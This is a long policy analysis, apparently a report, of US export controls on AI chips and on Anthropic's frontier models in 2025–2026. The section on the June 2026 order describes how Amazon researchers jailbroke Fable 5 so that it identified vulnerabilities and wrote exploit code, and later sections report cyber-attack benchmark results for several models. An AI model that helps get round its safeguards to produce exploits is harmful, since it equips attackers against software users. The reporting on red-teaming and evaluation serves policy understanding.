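| Embargoed countries | China, Russia, Iran and others under a US arms embargo, plus Macau | Licences refused by default |

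In the middle tier, a buyer could order up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without counting against its country's cap. The cap was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A Malaysian cloud company that wanted 5,000 H100s in one year, or 79 million TPP, would have needed a licence and used a tenth of Malaysia's cap.

A company could get more chips by applying for authorised status. Applicants based in the United States or a favoured ally could seek a worldwide authorisation, but had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in those countries and no more than 7% in any one other country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. Applicants based in middle-tier countries could seek an authorisation for a single country, which allowed up to about 320,000 advanced chips by the end of 2027.

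Authorised data centres had to meet the US government's strictest cybersecurity baseline for unclassified cloud services. They also had to guard their sites, vet staff, limit their dependence on suppliers from embargoed countries and report regularly to BIS. Like nuclear safeguards, these conditions tied supply to inspection, but the supplier's government carried out the inspections rather than an international agency.

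A middle-tier government could double its country's cap by signing an agreement with Washington to align its export controls and technology security with American policy. The Biden administration hoped these agreements would spread American security standards along with the chips.

### Second-class allies

The list of favoured allies included ten of the European Union's 27 members. Poland, Portugal, Greece, Austria and 13 others were in the middle tier with India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and the Gulf states. On the day of the announcement, two European commissioners, including Šefčovič, said they were concerned about the limits on some member states and that selling chips to the whole EU was in America's own interest. Polish ministers also protested.

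The objections were partly about status. Poland is a NATO member that buys large quantities of American weapons, and its government could not easily explain to voters why the United States trusted Spain with AI chips and not Poland. Treating EU members differently also fitted badly with the single market, since a company could build a data centre in Germany to serve Polish customers. And a country that planned to build its own AI industry had to accept that another government would decide how large that industry could grow.

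American companies also opposed the rule. Microsoft argued in February 2025 that the caps would push middle-tier countries to look elsewhere for AI infrastructure, which in practice meant China. Chinese companies had few chips to spare then, so the caps would probably have slowed construction in most countries before sending many buyers to Huawei.

On May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with most of the rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce it. One reason it gave was that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also links the decision to protests from industry and from American partners and allies. Nobody tested whether governments would have changed their export laws in exchange for a bigger cap.

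### Deals with governments and companies

The Trump administration replaced the tiers with negotiation. During the president's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones, including protections against the diversion of American technology, and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as its own.

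That November the Commerce Department approved exports to two state-backed companies, G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements. Even 35,000 of the older B200 chips, rated at about 36,000 TPP each, would total 1.26 billion TPP, well over what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed the entire UAE through ordinary licences.

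G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems to get American technology. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company under security assurances that the US and UAE governments supported. Because the concessions on each side can be dated, this is a clear case of bargaining. But the promises came from one company and one government that badly wanted chips, and other states did not have to accept the same terms.

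In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting complete American AI packages. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications for particular countries, and the US government helps the selected groups with financing and diplomacy. The programme's main aim is to make American products the standard abroad. Because the packages include security measures, a customer would accept these by contract, without its government passing a law.

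At the same time, the administration loosened the rule for China. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 there, which has roughly the same TPP as the H100 but more memory. According to Baker McKenzie, from January 15, 2026 licence officers reviewed such exports case by case instead of refusing them by default, if the exporter could show that there was enough supply for American customers.

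The BIS rule also set conditions on these licences. The buyer must screen its customers to keep out unauthorised remote users, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The applicant must list any remote users connected with eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. Chinese buyers had little chance to accept or reject these terms because Beijing was blocking H200 imports.

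### Subsidiaries and rented chips

A Chinese company that cannot import advanced chips can try to buy them through a foreign subsidiary. In November 2023, the United States began requiring a licence for chips going to any company with a parent in China, wherever the subsidiary was. The Diffusion Rule rewrote that part of the regulations, and when BIS stopped enforcing the new rule, lawyers could not be sure that the 2023 requirement still applied. According to Quartz (2026), this raised the question of whether Chinese AI companies had used operations in countries such as Malaysia to get Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance that the 2023 requirement had been in force all along (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

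A Chinese company could legally pay a data centre in a permitted country to run its programs and send back the results, which was simpler than acquiring the chips itself. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014.

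Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, describes one such arrangement. Nscale, a British cloud company, gave a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance access to the chips in a Norwegian data centre. The subsidiary accounted for 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Norway was one of the 18 favoured allies, so sorting countries by trustworthiness would not by itself have prevented the deal.

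### The rule of November 2026

BIS published a new interim rule on November 19, 2026, effective the same day. Its announcement said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule (BIS 2026). *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan 2026) quotes a CFR fellow who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

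Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says these countries present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, in which chips licensed for one destination end up in another. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the State Department or the national security adviser.

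Customers with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt from this requirement as long as the exporter files monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Bangkok without a licence, while a Thai competitor there needs one. The exemption suits the US government, which has more power over American companies than over foreign ones. It also gives American companies a commercial advantage, and the five governments have reason to suspect that this was part of the purpose.

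The second part of the rule applies to data centres in any foreign country. A supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is based in one of those places. BIS reviews applications case by case.

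Morrison Foerster draws attention to several features that make this control hard to avoid:

- It covers a later change of use. An operator that bought chips for local customers needs a licence before it starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, even if it did not take part in the original export.
- It adds together linked data centres, meaning sites that share work and data over a network as a single system.
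- It has no de minimis share, so putting a controlled chip inside a foreign-made server does not remove it from American jurisdiction.

If a Thai operator with 4,000 H100s rents 700 of them to a company whose parent is in Shenzhen, the rental totals 11.1 million TPP and needs no licence. Renting the company 500 at each of two linked sites would bring the total to 15.8 million TPP and require a licence.

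Operators that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster notes that BIS makes contestable claims in the rule about the legal status of earlier deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access, so operators that relied on the 2009 opinion may still face questions about those deployments.

The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in countries subject to licence requirements to convince foundries and packaging plants that their products are not controlled AI chips. It formally deletes the Diffusion Rule, including its classification for model weights.

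### What 12 million TPP can do

The threshold is easier to picture as a number of chips.

| Chip | TPP | Chips that reach 12 million TPP | Servers of eight chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | about 15,800 | about 760 | 95 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 333 | 42 |

A data centre at the threshold is small by current standards but still large enough to be useful. The 2,000 B200s in Norway amount to 72 million TPP, six times the threshold. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model in late 2024 took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. The run would take about five months on 760 H800s. A company could also rent just under the limit from several unconnected operators, though splitting one training run between them would be difficult.

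The threshold therefore mostly stops Chinese companies from renting enough chips abroad to train the largest models quickly. It still allows smaller models, research and much everyday use.

The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each person sees. BIS says these do not pose the same threat. ByteDance is one of the world's largest users of such systems, so it could argue that much of its rented computing power falls outside the rule. But the same chips can train a language model, and an operator sees little of what a customer's programs do unless it monitors them closely. How BIS checks whether customers qualify for this exemption may matter more than the exact threshold.

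### Smuggling and enforcement

Most of what is known about smuggling comes from cases that investigators or journalists happened to uncover, so nobody has a good count and estimates are wide. In 2025, CNAS researchers estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000.

The largest current case concerns Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore that bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips over two years. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. Singapore's police and customs had begun their own inquiry in February 2025 into servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia and possibly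 further.

In February 2026 Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence, though they warned her for giving inaccurate information and barred her from returning. The US Justice Department has since taken over the American criminal investigation, which was still open in November. Megaspeed says it takes its export control obligations extremely seriously and has hired a law firm to take an inventory of its chips. After two years of inquiries, neither government has publicly established where all the chips went. The US departments also said that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six other investigations under the Trump administration into the smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars.

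A licence does not guarantee that chips stay in the country they were licensed for. In late November a GB300 rack, a cabinet holding 72 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, turned up in Shanghai. Its Taiwanese maker, Gigabyte, said it was a licensed sample shipped to Malaysia in late 2025, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). Nobody has confirmed how it got to China.

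Other chips reached restricted buyers by different routes. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) found purchases by universities that Washington had specifically targeted. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* found that two American customers of Nvidia had Chinese owners. The November rule's exclusion for companies with American headquarters depends on where the ultimate parent is, so exporters will have to check who owns a buyer, even one based in California.

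Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that Nvidia has started to impose its own conditions, requiring cloud partners to keep at least 51% of their use non-Chinese. The article also reports that the black-market price in China of a server rack with B300 chips has risen steeply to $2.8 million. The high price suggests that smugglers cannot meet demand and that the controls therefore restrict supply, although demand for AI chips has been rising everywhere.

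Nvidia also plans to require location checks from cloud companies outside the United States. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports no start date and cites a CSET estimate that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from Shanghai, but not always southern Malaysia from Singapore. The checks also cannot show who is using a chip remotely.

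Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for choosing the five. It also asks whether new licences will work better than enforcing the existing rules. The Shanghai rack is a reason for doubt, since it had a licence. On November 29 Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said policy "has to be tightened up" if the latest chips had reached China. He announced no rule or date, according to Voltgrid News' *Hassett on NVIDIA Chips for China* (2026).

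### Consent or dependence

Malaysia has come closest to adopting the American conditions. On July 14, 2025, its trade ministry announced that anyone exporting or transshipping high-performance AI chips of American origin needed a Malaysian permit. The ministry used a catch-all clause in its strategic trade law that requires 30 days' notice for unlisted goods, while it considered adding the chips to its control list. Malaysian officials can now stop a shipment under their own law, regardless of what BIS does.

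Malaysia's permit rule covers only American chips. A state that had decided for itself that advanced AI chips were dangerous in the wrong hands would also control equivalent Chinese or European chips, as the Dutch control the lithography machines that Dutch companies make. The permits also apply only to shipments, so a Chinese company can still rent chips that stay in Malaysia.

The timing also suggests pressure. The announcement came less than two weeks after Bloomberg reported that Washington was drafting chip restrictions for Malaysia and Thailand, and while Malaysia was negotiating over American tariffs. A trade agreement the two governments signed that October also included a commitment on aligning with American export controls.

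Malaysia may still have had its own reasons, since its government wants foreign companies to build data centres there and a reputation for smuggling would put some of them off. Ireland and New Zealand joined the missile regime partly for a similar reason. But Malaysia got little in return for its permit rule, because 16 months later the United States put it on the list of five. By contrast, BIS gave up its claim over Dutch exports when the Netherlands adopted its own controls on chipmaking machines. In its summary of the November rule, BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in American export controls, and it mentions no exemption for countries that pass matching laws. The reward for copying the rule is therefore less clear to other governments than the penalty for doing nothing.

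Singapore has kept more distance from the US rules. Its foreign minister said in early 2025 that the country enforces multilateral export controls but has no legal duty to enforce another state's unilateral ones. Its prosecutors charged people in the server cases with fraud, for allegedly lying to suppliers about where the goods were going. These charges protect honest trade through Singapore and help Washington, but they don't require Singapore to accept that China should not have the chips.

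The remote access condition will probably be the hardest to spread. A government can see that smuggling server racks through its port harms its reputation, but renting computing power to a Chinese firm is ordinary business, and for a company such as Nscale it has been most of the business. The reason for the rule also depends on seeing China as a military rival, and most of the countries concerned do not see it that way.

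The United States has made it harder for other countries to consent to its rules by changing its position so often. Within two years it planned caps for most of the world, dropped them, allowed H200 sales to China and then required licences for friendly countries that rent similar chips to Chinese companies. A country that had copied the January 2025 rule into law would have had to rewrite that law at least twice by now to match US policy.

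Most large operators comply for now because they cannot build competitive data centres without Nvidia's chips. That would change if Chinese chips improved and became plentiful. Singapore's government is still reviewing the November rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

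## Frontier AI models: the US export order of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, to stop foreigners from using its two newest models. Export controls had never before restricted access to a running AI model. The order lasted 18 days. Other governments learned from it how much their access to AI depended on the US government, but it contained very little they could copy into their own laws.

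### Weights on the control list

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, best known for its caps on chips, also added AI model weights to the control list, as entry 4E091. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, exporters needed a licence to send certain weights to any country. The entry covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS excluded open-weight models, which anyone can download, and it generally has no jurisdiction over published information.

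The threshold is easier to grasp in chip time. Nvidia's H100 performs at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so one chip would need

10^26 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 1.01 × 10^11 seconds

which is about 28 million hours. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would take 117 days at full speed, and real training runs are slower than that. The entry covered only runs at least ten times as large as the final training run of DeepSeek's V3. In the *AI Diffusion Rule* BIS also told cloud companies to treat it as a warning sign if certain foreign customers wanted help training a model above the threshold.

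BIS controlled model weights because anyone who holds them can run the model without its developer's help or knowledge. The entry did not restrict ordinary foreign customers, who use a closed model over the internet and never receive a copy of the weights.

The Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations after BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, though many accounts treat the rule as dead from that date. GAO found that the announcement was not a final action, and the Commerce Department confirmed that the rule would remain there until a formal repeal. Entry 4E091 was therefore still on the control list in June 2026, when the department chose a different way to control a model. BIS deleted the entry on November 19, 2026, in the same rule that restricted renting chips to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster noted.

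### From voluntary review to a compulsory licence

In 2026 the US government worried that AI models could be used for hacking. In April, through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave an early version of its Mythos model to a few companies and agencies so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers did. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, said Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen.

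On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Under the order, developers could choose to show the government a new model up to 30 days before release, so that officials could check it for national security risks, especially cyber attacks. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the order expressly created no licensing or permit requirement. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the administration had reportedly planned a 90-day review and shortened it after lobbying.

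On June 5 a national security directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limited how the government could use their products. Anthropic was already in court over such limits. It had tried to prevent its models from being used for fully automated killing and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on June 9. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that appear to seek help with hacking.

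Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12. Such a letter binds one company without a published rule. This one required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. Under the regulations, a foreign person was anyone without American citizenship or lawful residence, wherever they were, including some of Anthropic's own staff. According to HSF Kramer, the company had 90 minutes to comply.

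Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that an American official had confirmed the letter's origin.

### Two accounts of the bypass

The government explained the order piecemeal. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the account of David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, found a jailbreak (a way to bypass a model's safeguards). The administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw Fable 5, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the export order as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put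 its consumer product ahead of safety.

*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who said Anthropic's handling of the problem had damaged the government's trust. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, as the *Wall Street Journal* had reported. He said another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assessed models.

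Anthropic responded on the evening of the order with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government's letter gave no details of the concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, someone had asked Fable 5 to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws, and the model had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already public or easy for other models to find. Before launch, the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that a narrow bypass should not lead to the recall of a model available to hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models. The statement did not mention an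 earlier request to fix or withdraw the model.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, confirmed that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities, and that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Three less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried could write the same exploit code.

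Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers got the model to do something its safeguards normally blocked, but they disagree about how much this would help an attacker. The government published no evidence. Anthropic named the models that could do the same work, and other researchers with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had the most to gain from the result. It also conceded more in its second account than in its first, which had not mentioned exploit code.

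The order's scope also reflected the Commerce Department's powers more than the danger. Export law does not restrict American criminals, who could use the same jailbreak just as well. Mythos 5 had been released only to selected partners, and the order cut off their access too. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the order against a company he was already fighting in court. These facts gave foreign governments good reason to wonder whether the security concern was a pretext, though they do not prove that it was.

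### How the order ended

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. On June 30 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, lifted the order on both models, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong. The company promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

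The episode changed what the June 2 executive order meant in practice. At the July hearing, a Democratic congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary scheme. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". In late June, OpenAI had already limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request and without a published order.

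Is-informed letters are quick partly because fewer officials have to agree to them. Kessler confirmed that the June letter did not go through the interagency review used for licence applications and said that none was required. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that applied to everyone.

The order ended quickly partly because of the harm it did at home. Anthropic could comply only by cutting off its American customers too, and Rozenshtein thought a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. A future order may do less harm at home. HSF Kramer noted that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the ban so that it could collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. With that data, the company could cut off only its foreign users.

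### Is a prompt an export?

BIS can require a licence only for an export, so the order's legality depended on whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner sends a question to Fable 5 and gets an answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16. The Commerce Department had tried to cover two kinds of transaction: sending the model out of the United States, and releasing it to a foreign national, which is a deemed export if it happens inside the country.

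The answer differs depending on what exactly the government wants to control.

| Object of control | Foreigners affected | Case for calling it an export | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Staff who handle them, anyone who receives a copy | The holder can run the model without its developer | Ordinary users never receive them |
| Particular answers | Users who ask for dangerous help | Information needed to develop or use a controlled item is itself controlled | The letter named whole models and no particular answers |
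| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Enough questions can reproduce some of its abilities | BIS had long treated remote use as outside its rules |

Rozenshtein calls model weights the cleanest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself. Few lawyers would dispute that a developer exports a model when it sends the weights to Toronto. But a strict control on weights would bar many foreign researchers at American companies from their own work, including some whom Anthropic would need to repair a faulty safeguard.

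The text of the regulations gives some support for controlling particular answers, because it defines technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Some hacking tools are on the control list because of the Wassenaar rules on intrusion software. If Fable 5 explained to a foreigner how to build one, Anthropic would arguably have exported controlled technology. But this reasoning covers only answers that contain such information, and the department did not specify in the letter which controlled items it had in mind. To justify a ban on every foreign user on this basis, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, a point on which the two sides disagreed.

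Treating all use as an export is harder to defend. BIS explained in 2016 that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because the technology has not been revealed to anyone. A Fable user sees text, not the weights, design or source code. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS had also said in several advisory opinions that a company exports nothing when it lets foreigners use software on an American server, provided they cannot download it and receive no code or controlled technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreign remote use of controlled technology. House members evidently thought existing law did not cover such use.

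The government's best answer is probably that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, in which a developer sends a rival's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has complained that foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, do this to its models, so it is awkward for the company to argue that users take nothing away. Harvard Law Review gives a counterexample from ordinary software. Programmers can work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, slowly and imperfectly, yet the deemed export rule does not cover finished programs. If the chance of recovering source code does not create an export, the chance of distillation should not either. However, the counterexample applies only to foreigners inside the United States, because sending a finished program abroad is an export.

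Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, gives a broader version of the government's case, in which export law has always covered intangible technology and software, and a frontier AI model is the kind of dual-use capability the law was meant for. This is a good argument for giving the government such a power, but a weaker argument that the 2026 regulations already did.

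The department's choice of legal basis weakened the order. It applied a section about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela to Canadians and Germans. It also relied on a law that lets agencies set interim controls on emerging technology. Sanctions law might have offered a firmer basis for a ban on services, since the Treasury already bans some cloud services to Russia. But sanctions law does not allow controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

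Anthropic negotiated over the order instead of suing. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access to the models, sued the government on June 23, arguing among other things that the models and their answers were informational materials. The Commerce Department lifted the order a week later, apparently before any court had ruled.

The November 2026 rule also did not settle whether using a computer remotely is an export. BIS restricted the chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies instead. With 4E091 gone, no entry on the control list is written for model weights, the part of a model that export law covers most clearly, though BIS can still send another letter.

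### Reactions abroad

In early June, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos, but the order ended that offer within days. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology sovereignty, called the cutoff "another wake-up call" for Europe. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reported similar calls for European AI from politicians who agree on little else, including Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Emmanuel Macron's party; his far-right rival Jordan Bardella; and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands.

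Canada had no exemption despite its close defence ties with the United States. Legion's lawsuit shows how this affected an ordinary business with staff on both sides of the border. Britain's AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, yet the order barred foreign government testers along with everyone else. Chatham House argued that this weakened the shared evidence governments would need in a crisis.

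*The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) compares the order with the Snowden affair of 2013, when Kerry was acting commerce secretary. After leaked files revealed American surveillance of internet traffic, President Obama reassured Americans that it did not apply to US citizens. People elsewhere concluded that it applied to them, and European customers began looking for alternatives to American technology companies. The EU's highest court has since struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States. The June order made the same distinction between Americans and everyone else, while the administration was trying to make American AI packages the standard abroad.

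Kerry also counts 46 countries that are putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects, which aim to build AI under national control. Most of these projects probably began before June 2026, so the worry behind them predates the order. Few of these countries could soon build a model as capable as Mythos. Their governments may find it easier to download Chinese open-weight models, which the US government cannot switch off.

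No foreign government appears to have adopted a comparable control in response. There was very little to copy, because the Commerce Department sent its conditions to one company in a confidential letter, with no capability threshold, list of trusted countries or test that a model could pass. A government that copied the order in July would also have been copying a measure that Washington had just withdrawn. In the missile and nuclear cases American officials approached their allies as fellow suppliers, but in June 2026 they treated British and French users the same as Chinese ones.

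The G7 countries discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most advanced models. Governments that joined would accept conditions in return for something valuable, as India did with the missile regime. But such a scheme shares access among a few governments and need not commit them to any controls of their own. Chatham House expected it to increase fears of a gap in cyber defences between members and other countries.

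China came closest to imitating the US order with its draft controls of October. The draft takes nearly the opposite position on the legal question, since it does not count online use of a Chinese model as an export and mainly restricts handing over the models themselves. That approach is close to 4E091, which the United States deleted a month later.

Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) foresees a more systematic policy, in which countries receive different versions of the same American model depending on how much Washington trusts them. American companies sold weakened encryption abroad in the 1990s, and customers turned to stronger foreign products when they were available. How soon customers could do the same with AI depends on how far the alternatives lag behind American models.

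### Kimi K3 and the gap in hacking ability

Three weeks after the order ended, CAISI and AISI jointly tested a Chinese model, Kimi K3. Moonshot AI had released it online on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. CAISI (2026) published the results on July 23.

One test, ExploitBench, consists of 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model gets a description of a flaw and tries to build a working attack, which it can do in stages, from crashing the program to running any code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking a month earlier.

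The other test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts and could process up to 100 million tokens (chunks of text) per attempt.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench attacks that could run any code on the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
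| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 never reached the most dangerous stage of ExploitBench, which the best American models reached about half the time. On these numbers, it was not a substitute for Mythos 5 in July 2026, and a hostile government that lost access to Mythos could not have downloaded anything as good.

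The single complete network attack matters too. Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one in April, and three months later a model whose developer planned to give it away did the same. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network was also easier to attack than a real one because it had no defenders, set off no alarms and contained a deliberate way in.

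The institutes tested the American models with safeguards switched off to measure their maximum capability, but ordinary users get them with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. An attacker without special access therefore had to choose between a stronger model that usually refuses and a weaker one that usually helps, so the practical gap for that attacker was smaller than the gap in the table.

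UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short hacking tasks, and a model nearly seven months older on simulated networks. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If a gap of four to seven months held, open-weight models would match Mythos 5 between October 2026 and January 2027. AISI cautioned that its figures did not predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large jump that closed models made in April.

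Even a permanent ban on foreign access would therefore probably have kept these abilities from a determined adversary for only months, whereas missile controls delayed some programmes by years. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that the United States cannot stop the spread of frontier AI with export controls and should regulate it at home instead. A delay of a few months still has some value because defenders can use the time to repair their software, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing. But the June order cut off foreign defenders' access during that time.

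The Kimi K3 tests also offer another way for countries to reach common norms. CAISI, which belongs to the department that sent the June letter, tested with AISI and so gave two governments the same results for a third country's model. They used one test that any researcher can download and another whose design AISI has described publicly. Other governments can use the results without accepting American jurisdiction or giving up a sale. The June letter had no threshold for action, and shared measurements make it easier to agree on one. Anthropic has proposed a common scale for jailbreak severity for much the same reason.

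Testing is much less demanding than an export control because nobody has to refuse a customer, which partly explains why two governments could do it so soon after the order. The institutes published their findings four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights, and neither had the power to delay the release. The two governments were also allies that already worked together, so their cooperation is weak evidence that China or the many governments now buying their own AI would accept the same tests. Developers in those countries would have to let foreign officials examine a model before release, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and the Commerce Department's letter three days after the launch gave them a reason to hesitate.

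## Which mechanisms spread the rules

Japan wrote its own control on chipmaking equipment within ten months of the American rule. The main nuclear suppliers took 14 years to agree on the condition for nuclear exports that Congress had made law in 1978. How quickly other countries adopt a rule is a poor guide to how long it lasts. The nuclear condition still holds in 2026. The Wassenaar members accepted a 64-bit limit on mass-market encryption after about two years of American lobbying, but it lasted only two more years.

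The first row of the table covers the Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc, a useful benchmark for later controls. The United States first required licences for that trade in late 1948, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991).

| Case | First US rule | First foreign adoption | Lag | Who adopted | Who refused | Did the US keep its rule? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
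| Trade with the Soviet bloc | Late 1948 | CoCom, 1949 | About 1 year | 17 states by 1989, including the US | Europeans defied the 1982 pipeline sanctions | Yes, but eased it for China | Lasted until 1994 |
| Missile technology | November 1982 | Six allies, April 1987 | Over 4 years | 35 members today | North Korea, Iran, Pakistan; China in part | Mostly, looser for drones since 2020 | Durable, unevenly enforced |
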